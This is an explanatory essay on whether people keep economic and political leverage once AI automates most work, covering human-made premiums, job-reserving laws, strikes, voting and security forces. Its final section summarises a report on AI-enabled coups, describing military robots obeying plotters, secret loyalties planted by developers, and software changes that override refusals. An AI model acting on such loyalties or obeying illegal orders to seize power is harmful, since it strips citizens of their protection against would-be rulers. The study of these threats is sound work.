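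Telling buyers whether a human or an AI had designed each game made no measurable difference. Across the studies, the AI's games had an advantage of 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them. But the human designers also used AI to write their code, so no game was purely human work. Buyers played for about a minute and knew nothing else about the designers. The experiment also didn't offer the AI's games at a lower price, which would have been a harder test of any preference for human designers.

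Buyers seem to value human origin in objects that few people can own. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21% more. They apparently assumed that AI could always make more. Artists who sell rare objects may therefore keep earning a premium for human work, unlike designers of mass-market games.

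An artist can collect that premium only if buyers know who made the work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. People called their favourite picture human 76.6% of the time, while other people called the same pictures human 54.6% of the time. At least a third of those who most disliked AI art chose an AI-made favourite that they believed was human. A dishonest seller could therefore charge the premium for AI-made work, and human artists would need some trusted way to prove their authorship.

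### Care and conversation

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* pooled earlier studies and found that people rated AI replies about one standard deviation more empathetic than doctors' replies. But nearly all such studies hid who had written the replies, according to *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, so they measure the quality of the replies and can't show whether people prefer to hear from a human.

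Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, separately varied who wrote a reply and who respondents were told had written it. They asked 1,455 people, nearly all past or current patients of one US health system, to rate replies to imagined messages about a prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer. On a five-point satisfaction scale, respondents rated replies written by a 2023 AI model 0.30 points higher than those written by clinicians. They rated replies 0.13 points lower when told that AI, rather than a clinician, had written them. The preference for a human was less than half as large as the AI's advantage in quality.

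Some studies find a stronger effect. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, unless people believed the replies came from AI. When the replies were accurately labeled, human and AI replies did equally well.

Preferences can also change with use. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Between 63% and 75% chose the AI. In two of the studies, the researchers then randomly assigned people to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In a separate four-week trial of 981 people,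 daily conversations also moved preferences towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

AI can compete most easily with human workers whom the client doesn't know. Before the four-week trial, more participants preferred a human for personal matters, perhaps because the question did not specify a stranger and they thought of friends or therapists. Established carers and ministers may therefore keep their clients for years, while newcomers struggle to attract any. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* suggests that people would get this kind of work through people they know.

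Imas cites Starbucks as an example of customers rejecting automation. The company automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas. But it also brought back comfortable seats and ceramic cups, so customers may have returned for those.

### Jobs people think machines should not do

Some people object to automation on moral grounds, no matter what a machine can do. Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI, and 58% if AI could do the work better and more cheaply. According to the abstract quoted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, remained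 off-limits because respondents found automating them morally repugnant.

These answers are opinions about what society should allow, and they may not predict what people would buy. Someone who thinks AI therapy is wrong might still use it when no human therapist is available. Moral objections would protect more jobs if they led to laws requiring human workers.

### Why human work became expensive

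In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why live performance becomes more expensive as technology improves, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a chair maker produces 10 chairs a day, which sell for $10 each. If wages are the only cost, the chair maker earns $100 a day. A string quartet must also pay each of its four players $100 a day, or they will leave to make chairs. A day's performance therefore costs $400, the price of 40 chairs.

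Better tools then let each chair maker produce 100 chairs a day. If chairs still cost $10, chair makers earn $1,000 a day, and musicians must earn the same. The concert now costs $4,000, or 400 chairs, although four people still play the same music for the same length of time.

Imas argues that demand for work whose value depends on a person doing it would help workers after automation. Machine-made goods would become cheap, leaving people with more money to spend, and much of it would go to such work. He cites research attributing over 75% of past shifts between sectors, such as from farming to services, to rising incomes rather than changing prices. Rich households already spend disproportionately on restaurants, entertainment and education.

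However, the example depends on musicians being able to leave for the chair factory. If robots make all the chairs, that alternative disappears, and former chair makers may take up music. If audiences spend $40,000 a day on concerts, an increase from 40 musicians to 400 would cut each musician's daily earnings from $1,000 to $100. A preference for human workers therefore gives little protection to any one of them when millions are looking for work, although a star whom audiences want in particular could keep a high fee.

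Paid workers might also compete with volunteers. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. A third of workers valued their job mainly for its own sake, and 57% of that group said they would spend their time volunteering or caring for others if they lost the job but kept an income.

Trammell, replying to Imas's essay, doubts that spending would keep shifting towards work done by people. He argues that society is hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, yet the share it spends on human performers is still close to zero, because people keep inventing other things to buy. In a joint interview with Patel, he imagined a medieval Mongolian who expected his rich descendants to soon have enough horses, yogurt and tents and spend the rest of their money on singers.

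### Whether high pay would invite machines

Restrepo suggests that people might keep some supplementary work, such as hospitality and live performance, because growth does not depend on it. But the cost of the computing power that could replace them limits their pay. If a machine would need *a* units of computing power to match an hour of someone's work, and each unit could produce goods worth *A* elsewhere, then

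hourly wage ≤ *A* × *a*

Some jobs stay human because people do them for less than it would cost to use AI. Suppose an AI could match an hour with a good therapist, but only by using computing power that could otherwise produce goods worth $80. A therapist who charged $100 an hour would lose clients to the AI, but one who charged $50 would keep them, and the computing power would go to more valuable uses.

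Restrepo expects enough computing power to make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child away from far better AI treatment for lack of it. This is persuasive for medicine, where parents mainly want the child to recover, but not for a football match, where a fan who wants to watch people play will not accept a robot however well it plays. In that case *a* is infinite, which Restrepo's model assumes cannot happen.

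The economist Anton Korinek has written with Megan Juelfs, and later with Donghyun Suh, about "nostalgic jobs", which people keep although machines could do them. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* cites Korinek and Suh's finding that enough of these jobs, such as priest and judge, could keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. In return, society would give up a growing share of its potential output. Nottingham also reports Trammell's objection that high wages create a reason to automate the work.

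High wages for human workers would give companies a reason to find ways around the preference for them. A company could pass off AI work as human, develop entertainment that people like better than concerts, or give away AI companions until customers got used to them. It could also reduce the human part of each job. If a doctor now spends half an hour on each patient, but patients care only that a person spends ten minutes explaining the diagnosis, a hospital could treat the same number of patients with a third as many doctors.

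### Who would pay

Under near-universal automation most customers would have no wages to spend. They would need income from shares, land, savings or the state. Let *M* be all the income people receive from such sources, and suppose they spend a fraction *h* of their total income on human work. The workers' wages *W* are also part of that total, so *W* = *h*(*M* + *W*), which gives

*W* = *hM*/(1 − *h*)

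Every $100 of outside income supports about $43 in wages if people spend 30% of their income on human work, and about $11 if they spend 10%. Money leaves the human economy whenever someone buys a machine-made product, and Patel points out that machines don't return that money by buying coffee from human baristas.

The formula treats everyone alike, but a few owners might receive most of *M*. Patel noted that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares, which pay for data centres. Imas replied that rich people would consume more if returns on investment fell. Even then, workers would compete for a few very rich customers, each of whom could choose from a huge number of applicants.

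State payments would give these workers a wider range of customers. But the government would then have leverage over the workers as well as over the customers who live on its payments. A therapist whose clients all relied on a government cheque would lose those clients' fees if the government stopped paying.

### A wage is not leverage

Customers decide what these workers earn, but the workers' leverage over a ruler depends on what the ruler loses if they stop working. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that after automation "we would not be missed".

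Suppose 10,000 carers visit 50,000 older people. Machines handle the meals, washing and medicine, and the carers provide company, which is worth $200 a month to each client beyond the fee. With so many people out of work, a client could find another carer within a month, at a cost of $100 for checks and introductions. By striking, the carers could win at most $300 per client ($200 for a month without company plus $100 for finding a replacement), or $1,500 per carer. A client who has known the same carer for ten years might pay much more to keep that person. Either way, the money would come from lonely people, and the strike would do almost no harm to the government.

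Carers have more leverage today than they would if AI did nearly all other work, because other people's jobs depend on theirs. On 24 October 1975 about 90% of women in Iceland stopped work, including housework and childcare. Fathers had to take their children to work, many businesses closed, and parliament passed an equal-pay law the following year. If machines had been doing the fathers' jobs, the fathers could have stayed at home with the children.

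Footballers could win much more, though mainly from their clubs. In 1961 English players threatened to strike, and the Football League abolished its maximum wage of £20 a week. American football players did worse when they went on strike in 1987. Their clubs cancelled one week of games and then hired other people to play in their place, and the strikers returned after 24 days without a deal.

Suppose a sports league's 500 players earn their clubs $200 million a month beyond wages. If they went on strike, replacement players would bring in half as much and need two years to become equally popular. The strike could then cost the clubs $100 million a month for 24 months, or $2.4 billion, which is $4.8 million per player. But the players could use the threat of a strike to demand schools or a basic income from the government only if the government needed the clubs' owners or feared the fans.

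Performers have occasionally won benefits for other workers. From 1942 to 1944, the American musicians' union refused to make records, even after President Roosevelt asked it to stop. Record companies at first released recordings they had stockpiled, but later agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a fund that hired unemployed musicians for free public concerts. The union had leverage because the companies could not make new instrumental recordings without its members. They would have had an alternative if AI had been able to produce popular music.

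Clergy have also withheld their services. In 1208, during a dispute over who should be archbishop of Canterbury, Pope Innocent III ordered the clergy in England to stop most church services. Ordinary worshippers lost Mass and church burials, while King John profited for a time by seizing church property and collecting its income. He gave in only after five years, when he faced a French invasion and could not rely on his barons.

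Replacing clergy can be riskier than replacing footballers. In 1791 France's revolutionary government began replacing priests who refused to swear loyalty to its new church laws. Many parishioners rejected the new priests, and their anger contributed to an armed revolt in the Vendée two years later. The old priests were in a strong position because their followers were attached to them in particular and willing to fight. This raised *F*, the cost of coercion in the ceiling.

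### Moral authority and audiences

People with moral authority or a large audience can influence a government without stopping work. In February 1986 Cardinal Jaime Sin, the archbishop of Manila, appealed on the radio for people to protect soldiers who had turned against the Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos. Huge crowds responded, filling the roads around the soldiers' bases. Marcos's troops refused to attack the crowds, and he fled the country within days. The appeal succeeded partly because of that refusal, so it might have failed against machines that followed orders.

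The footballer Marcus Rashford relied on public opinion rather than threatening to miss matches. In June 2020 he published a letter asking the British government to keep providing meal vouchers to poor children over the summer. Ministers had refused, but they changed their minds the day after his letter, and about 1.3 million children in England became eligible. Rashford had millions of followers, and the government worried about what voters would think.

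Performers might find it harder to reach audiences if a few AI companies controlled what people saw, since those companies could hide a critic's messages or promote artificial celebrities who never criticised anyone. Even a performer who kept a large following would have much less influence over a government that those followers could not vote out.

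## Jobs and votes that the law reserves for people

A legal reservation is a law, licence or contract that requires a human in a role, whatever machines can do. The requirement still applies if customers stop preferring human work.

The law often reserves jobs for people by requiring a licence. In most countries only a licensed person may practise medicine or law, and a machine cannot hold the licence. Other laws require people to make certain decisions. Juries consist of people, and Delaware law requires company directors to be "natural persons", as Arbel and colleagues note. Since 2025 California has required a doctor or another qualified clinician, rather than an algorithm, to make any decision that a treatment is medically unnecessary. Crew rules set how many people must be aboard a plane or train. Union contracts can also restrict machines, but they bind only the employers who sign them,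 and they expire.

A law that reserves a job for people can do little for the workers who hold it. New Jersey has banned motorists from pumping their own petrol since 1949, so every station hires attendants. The work needs little training, and attendants still earn low wages. Under near-universal automation, millions of unemployed people could apply for a job like that, whereas a licence that few people can get protects the worker as well as the job.

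### What a reservation adds to a strike

In the formula for the ceiling on concessions, reserving a job for people lengthens the time it takes to replace them, because employers must change the law before they can use the machines. Suppose 100,000 truck drivers go on strike, costing their employers $2 billion a month. Driverless trucks would take three months and $1 billion to bring in.

| Law | Months to replace | Ceiling | Per driver |
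|---|---|---|---|
| No reservation | 3 | $7 billion | $70,000 |
| Reservation that takes two years to repeal | 27 | $55 billion | $550,000 |
| Reservation that lawmakers suspend after one month | 4 | $9 billion | $90,000 |

A damaging strike gives lawmakers a reason to suspend the law that reserves driving jobs for people, so drivers could lose most of their leverage by striking. Governments step in when a strike threatens enough people. In December 2022 the US Congress imposed a contract on railway workers before they could walk out, although four of their twelve unions had voted against it.

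Massachusetts lawmakers could not suspend the rule that reserves criminal defence work for lawyers, because the US Constitution guarantees a lawyer to poor defendants who face prison. In May 2025, many of the private lawyers who take these cases stopped accepting new ones over low pay. Courts had to release some defendants and dismiss some charges. In August, the legislature raised the lawyers' pay by $20 an hour over two years. It also funded hundreds of additional public defenders and made it a possible breach of competition law for lawyers to jointly refuse cases in future, which would weaken another stoppage.

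### Dockworkers and cranes

The International Longshoremen's Association represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, whose ports handle more than half of US ocean imports, according to Maritime Professional's *US Port Labor Talks to Resume on Tuesday*. The dockworkers went on strike for three days in October 2024. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that President Biden declined to use his legal power to intervene, and that Donald Trump, then president-elect, backed the union's fight against automation. The employers settled shortly before a second strike deadline in January 2025.

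The *Master Contract* between USMX, the employers' alliance, and the ILA, the dockworkers' union, runs until September 2030 and raises top basic pay from $39 to $63 an hour. It bans terminals and cargo equipment "devoid of human interaction", as well as remotely operated cranes for loading ships. That wording might still allow one person to oversee twenty cranes, so a separate rule on new yard cranes matters more. Employers may run these cranes remotely, but an ILA member must control their movements, and each crane needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving trucks and ships at once.

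The union can delay other new technology but cannot veto it. An employer must bargain over staffing for up to 120 days. If a joint committee cannot then settle the dispute, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. An employer who breaks the rules owes $10,000 a day, and the union may stop work if that employer refuses to admit the violation.

The union mostly defended the protections it already had. S&P Global (2023) noted that the previous contract also prohibited full automation. The ILA had wanted to reverse earlier concessions on semi-automated yard cranes but did not succeed.

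Enforcement has also been difficult. The operating company at the Port of Virginia installed automated cranes in Norfolk without consulting the ILA, and in August 2025 the union sued the state port authority that owns the company. The authority replied that the contract did not bind it. A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026, mainly on technical grounds, so the union can file again, according to Chirls in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*.

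Shippers and their customers pay for these protections. gCaptain put the cost of an extra worker to watch a semi-automated crane at $100,000 to $150,000 a year. Virginia planned to add 36 such cranes, so one extra worker for each would cost $3.6 million to $5.4 million a year. The final contract gives operators more to do than watch the crane, though practice may differ.

How much the rules slow ports down is harder to estimate. *Robots On the Loading Dock* cites figures of more than 113 containers an hour at Shanghai's automated Yangshan port and about 25 at Oakland, California. The ILA's rules cannot explain that gap, because Oakland is on the West Coast, where a different union's contract allows fully automatic cranes.

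Dockworkers also collect income from the shipping container, an earlier technology that replaced much of their work. Since 1960, employers have paid a royalty on cargo in containers that members of the International Longshoremen's Association did not pack, and the money supplements members' wages. The royalty is close to a right to income from the technology, but it lasts only as long as the union can get it renewed.

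### Therapists and chatbots

Illinois therapists gained legal protection without a strike when the state enacted *Public Act 104-0054* in August 2025. The law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for scheduling and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect their emotions or make independent treatment decisions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. According to MeriTalk, the law is meant to protect patients and preserve jobs. The state's association of social workers supported the law.

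By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). States already license therapists, and *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that the bans rely largely on that power. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) describes a bill California lawmakers considered that would require a licensed professional to validate AI advice. Utah instead allows mental health chatbots that disclose that they are software.

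The Illinois law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that are not presented as therapy, so companies may be able to avoid it by relabelling their products. Newsday reported that the chatbot company Earkick stayed available in Illinois and stopped using therapy and medical terms. People who cannot afford a therapist may therefore still find a chatbot, but one that no regulator has checked as a treatment.

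The law gives therapists little collective leverage. Many work for themselves, and American competition law generally forbids independent professionals from acting together to set fees or refuse work.

### Truck drivers and second pilots

California's truck drivers failed to get their jobs protected by law, despite overwhelming support among lawmakers. In 2023 the legislature voted 69 to 4 and 36 to 2 for a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, to require a trained person in driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and he vetoed a similar bill in 2024. In April 2025 the state's vehicle regulator proposed rules that would let companies test heavy driverless trucks.

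Texas already allowed driverless trucks. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, began running them between Dallas and Houston with empty cabs in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because Paccar, the trucks' manufacturer, asked it to. Aurora said its system did not need one. The observer's job depended on Paccar's request, which Paccar could withdraw at any time without a legislative vote.

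US regulations require at least two pilots on every scheduled airliner, and the pilots' unions campaign to keep that rule. Aircraft makers have asked European regulators to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. In June 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could show that flying with one pilot at the controls was as safe as flying with two. A second pilot who costs $200 an hour adds only about $1.10 to each fare per hour of flight on a plane with 180 passengers.

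But the agency's conclusion depends on the state of cockpit technology, and airline crews have shrunk before. Large jets once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. American pilots' unions fought to keep a third crew member until 1981, when a presidential task force found that two people could fly the new jets safely. Flight engineers then disappeared as airlines retired their older planes.

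### Writers and actors

Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for 118. Under the writers' contract, AI could not count as a writer and studios could not force writers to use it. The actors' contract required studios to get an actor's consent to create and use a digital copy of that actor. To use a wholly artificial performer, studios mainly had to notify the union and bargain with it, so the contract did not reserve acting for humans. Both contracts lasted three years, and the unions had to negotiate the clauses again in 2026.

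The contracts also did not bind producers who had not signed them. In September 2025 a small company promoted an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood, and the actors' union could do little except condemn it.

Copyright law may protect writers better. In March 2025 a US appeals court confirmed that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright. A studio that used only AI to write a script could struggle to stop others from copying it, so studios have a reason to keep human writers. They may not need many, since one person can contribute enough for a script to qualify while AI writes most of it.

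### Who keeps the law in place

Workers in reserved jobs are hard to replace because of the law. If their power is all that keeps that law in place, the reasoning is circular, because they would need to be hard to replace already. The law therefore needs support from something other than their power.

Allies can give a small group of workers leverage for a time. In November 2026, about 250 security guards threatened to strike at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. They made up about 2% of their union's workforce there, according to Schuler's *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal* (2026). But thousands of dockworkers might have refused to cross their picket lines, which could have closed terminals handling about 85% of Long Beach's cargo and a third of Los Angeles's. If machines had replaced those dockworkers, the guards would have had no such allies.

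Reservations are also easier to keep when they protect few people, because few voters notice the cost. Suppose a law keeps 100,000 drivers in work at a cost of $50,000 a year each, or $5 billion. That is $50 for each of 100 million voters, while each driver could lose a livelihood if the law were repealed. If similar laws protected 10 million jobs, they would cost each voter $5,000 a year, and repeal would become a major election issue.

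Voters sometimes repeal laws that reserve jobs for people. Railway firemen used to shovel coal on steam engines, and contracts and state laws kept them on diesel trains for decades after there was no coal to shovel. In 1964 California's voters approved a measure, promoted by the railways, that removed the state's protection for those jobs.

Rights written into a constitution are harder to repeal. Thirteen American states can block any amendment to the US Constitution, so the right to a jury in serious criminal cases is very secure legally. England has no such barrier, and in December 2025 the British government proposed ending jury trials for many offences in England and Wales because of a huge court backlog.

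Liability can also keep people in a job, because victims and insurers want someone who can lose a licence or go to prison. Public trust can protect pilots' jobs in the same way. Both protections depend on what people believe about machines, and a long record of safe automatic flights could change those beliefs.

### When a human only signs

A law may require a person to make a decision, but that person may simply approve what a computer recommends. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, over two months, doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims that a computer system had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, less than one doctor would work in a month. If they had spent ten minutes on each claim, Cigna would have needed about 150 full-time doctors.

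The same could happen under some of the therapy laws. Vermont lets professionals use AI if they first review and approve the services, according to Digital Health Insights. Illinois also allows AI to draft treatment plans for a therapist's approval, but its ban on AI talking to clients protects more work, because a person still has to talk to them.

Licensed people whose signatures are required can refuse to sign, and sometimes they have a duty to refuse. But an employer that needs only a few signatures can look for licensed people who will sign, and can dismiss those who read the documents more carefully than it wants. The ILA's rule of one operator per crane is harder to weaken because it fixes the number of people.

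### Places without the law

Reserving a job for people protects it less when customers can go elsewhere. The dockworkers' contract covers every major port on the East and Gulf coasts, so a shipper can't avoid it by moving cargo from Savannah to Charleston. It would have to use the West Coast, Canada or Mexico and pay for a longer journey overland. A company can offer a chatbot in Illinois from anywhere, and the state would struggle to fine one with no office or money in the United States. Trials and local deliveries are safer because they have to happen where the law applies.

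A national government can also override local rules. Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, but six months later AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no sign that the administration had sued any state. States had meanwhile introduced more AI bills than the year before.

Countries face slower pressure to drop laws that reserve roles for people. If such laws held one country's growth to 8% a year while a rival that started with an equal-sized economy grew at 10%, the first country's economy would be about 31% smaller than the rival's after 20 years. Its government might then drop the laws to keep up militarily, even if voters liked them.

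### The vote as a reserved role

Voting is the most widely held role that the law reserves for people, since nearly every adult citizen can vote. Candidates cannot replace hostile voters with machines. A single vote has almost no effect, but a large group of voters can remove a government. Voters can also protect their reserved role more easily than truck drivers can protect theirs, because voters choose the people who write the law.

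Voters do not need to work to have this leverage. In July 2024 the British government withdrew a winter heating payment from about 10 million pensioners, who had no labour to withhold. After heavy losses in local elections the following May, it restored the payment to most of them.

Voters could have even more reason to tax and redistribute after automation. In 1981 the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published a model of how majorities choose taxes. In a simple version, the government taxes all income at a rate *t* and shares the money equally, but taxation wastes a fraction *t*²/2 of average income. A voter with income *y*, where average income is *m*, ends up with

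(1 − *t*)*y* + (*t* − *t*²/2)*m*

The middle voter is best off when the tax rate is *t* = 1 − *y*/*m*, where *y* is that voter's income and *m* is the average income. If the middle voter earns half the average, they want a 50% tax. If automation leaves them with 5% of the average, their preferred rate rises to 95%, and the tax makes them about ten times better off than they would be with no tax.

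Real democracies often redistribute much less than this model implies, and politicians have so far shown little interest in compensating people whom AI displaces. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of the politicians' proposals for responding to AI's effects on work, 55.2% were to promote and invest in AI, 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it, and 2.3% were to compensate workers. Radical-left parties supported restriction most consistently, while radical-right parties mostly favoured adoption, even though workers at risk of automation are more likely to vote for them. These speeches predate any mass unemployment, so demands for compensation could still grow.

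Bell and Korinek argue in *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024) that inequality gives the rich more influence over politics, which weakens democracy and makes inequality harder to reduce. A sudden loss of jobs could speed up this cycle. On this view, waiting to tax AI's owners may be risky, because voters have the most power to do it before those owners become much richer.

A deeper objection is that voters depend on more people than those who enforce the result. Officials have to register voters and count ballots, and journalists have to be able to report what the government does. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after the state introduced literacy and property tests. The US Constitution still banned racial discrimination in voting, and landowners still needed Black workers, but neither protected the Black vote.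 This is evidence against relying on written rights or economic need. Black citizens regained the vote on a large scale only after the Voting Rights Act of 1965, when federal officials went to the South to register them.

Election officials can also protect a result. In January 2021 Trump, who had lost Georgia by 11,779 votes, asked the state's top election official to "find" 11,780 more, and the official refused. American elections rely on more than half a million temporary poll workers, so large-scale fraud would need many accomplices. If software controlled by the government kept the voter rolls, counted the ballots and decided what news people saw, far fewer people could expose fraud or refuse to take part in it.

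The law could also reserve the job of counting votes for people. In 2009 Germany's constitutional court ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge, and Germans still vote on paper and count the ballots by hand. Thousands of people could therefore expose a false result, though they could not force a defeated government to leave office.

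## Soldiers and police

Most other kinds of leverage depend on someone who will use force, whether to evict a tenant, enforce a court's judgment or remove a government that has lost an election. A ruler could therefore do without almost every other kind of worker before doing without soldiers and police.

Soldiers and police are also unusually hard to coerce. *F* in the ceiling on concessions is mostly the cost of sending armed people to make someone obey, so a ruler who wants to coerce the army needs a second armed force. Many rulers keep a palace guard partly for that reason. Police on their own are easier to replace. When about 1,100 Boston police officers went on strike in 1919, the governor of Massachusetts sent in the State Guard, and the city replaced all the strikers.

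Soldiers and police can use their leverage for themselves, by demanding higher pay or control of state companies, or by staging a coup. They can also refuse to attack the public, which protects people who have no leverage. Egypt's army did both within three years. In January 2011 it announced that it would not use force against the crowds in Cairo, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned eleven days later. In July 2013 it removed his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi. The next month, security forces killed at least 817 people while clearing a sit-in by Morsi's supporters, according to Human Rights Watch.

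### How often security forces refuse

The best-known figures on refusal come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a defection only when the security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, which excluded ordinary desertion.

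Among campaigns that the government met with violence, defections more than quadrupled the odds of success. Leaving partial successes aside, that would raise a 25% chance of success to about 60%. Defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded without a large-scale defection, civil servants or other civilians sometimes changed sides instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

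They had expected nonviolent methods to make soldiers more likely to defect, but found no statistically significant effect. Their data also cannot show how much defections contribute to success, because soldiers may abandon a government that is already losing. The data set has one entry per campaign, for the year it peaked, so it does not record whether soldiers defected before or after the government began to lose. It also leaves out movements that governments crushed before anyone noticed them, which probably makes nonviolence look more successful than it is.

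In 2018 the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley questioned how such data sets classify campaigns, pointing out that protesters rioted or threw petrol bombs in many uprisings labeled nonviolent. Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. Governments have learned from earlier defeats, and Peace Science Digest lists paying off a ruler's inner circle as one way they keep supporters loyal.

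### Belgrade and Beijing

In an interview published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Chenoweth gave Serbia in 2000 as a much-cited case of security forces changing sides. President Slobodan Milošević had refused to accept his defeat in an election that September. Workers at the Kolubara mines, which supplied the coal for about half of Serbia's electricity, went on strike, and the police sent there gave way when thousands of supporters arrived. On 5 October hundreds of thousands of people filled Belgrade. Police fired tear gas, but most did not shoot, and the crowd took over parliament and the state television station. Milošević conceded the next day. According to Chenoweth, one policeman who was asked why he had ignored an order to fire said he knew his children were in the crowd.

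Other members of the security forces had less admirable motives. Milorad Ulemek, who commanded a feared special police unit, met the opposition leader Zoran Đinđić the night before and agreed to keep his men out of it. A year later the unit mutinied and blocked a motorway until the government replaced the heads of the security service. In 2003 one of its officers shot and killed Đinđić, who was by then prime minister, and a court later convicted Ulemek of organising the murder. The unit had protected the public in 2000 by standing aside, but it later used the same power against the elected government.

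In Beijing in May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. The government removed him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. China's leaders needed an army but could replace Xu, so his troops went in under other officers, alongside units from distant provinces. The army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

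### Mass armies and the vote

Soldiers have also gained leverage from their numbers. For about a century, governments needed millions of soldiers to win wars, which gave ordinary families bargaining power.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) traces the rise and fall of mass armies to changes in transport and communications. It uses figures on the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, a large army had to live off the land it marched through, and one with a million soldiers would soon have starved. Trains could carry food and ammunition, so a state could put 10% of its population in the field. Army sizes rose sharply after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in war, and fell after about 1970, as guided missiles let armies hit distant targets precisely. The French Revolution of 1789, which historians often credit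 with inventing the mass army, had no clear effect across the 13 countries.

Onorato and colleagues' finding about railways is more secure than their finding about missiles. Governments seldom built extra track because they expected a war, so large armies probably did not cause the railways. But a country might buy missiles because it had already decided to have a smaller army.

Several economists argue that mass armies forced rulers to share more of what they had. Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni propose that elites provided public goods and took less for themselves so that people would agree to fight (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017). Rulers could withdraw promised benefits once the war was over. According to research that von Knebel cites, giving soldiers the vote made the promises more believable, because soldiers could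 then defend the benefits themselves. Onorato and colleagues cite work that links the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes and a steep fall in the income share of the very rich.

Military service did not always bring political rights. Black Americans fought in both world wars while southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting, and the Soviet Union had one of the largest armies in history without holding a free election. Voting rights have also survived the end of mass armies. The United States ended conscription in 1973 without taking away anyone's vote, although it still needed its citizens' work and taxes.

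Privately owned guns have been a poor substitute for leverage inside the army. Von Knebel reports little correlation between how heavily armed a country's citizens are and whether it is a democracy. Libyans owned about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet the rebels who overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 needed NATO air support.

### Machines that would not refuse

In the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let one person or a small group seize power without persuading soldiers to help. They say coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A coup leader who could replace soldiers with machines would not have to overcome that loyalty.

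For a military coup of this kind, robots must first be able to replace soldiers completely. Armies must then deploy them widely, which Davidson and his co-authors expect because no army would want to fall behind a rival. Finally, enough of the robots must obey the plotters. They might do so because a head of state insisted that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, and nobody settled what they should do when his orders are illegal. The robots might be secretly loyal to someone at the company that developed them. Or a small group might have sole access to AI so capable that nobody else could stop it. The plotters would not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed out.

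Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that all this requires AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. They also expect armies to be cautious, and lawmakers and the public to press for machines that obey the law. People refuse orders for many different reasons, so an illegal order given to 100,000 soldiers will usually meet some resistance. Law-abiding robots would arguably refuse more reliably, because they have no pension to lose and no fear of prison. But if 100,000 robots run the same software, they may all refuse or all obey, and a ruler who can change the software can overcome every refusal at once.

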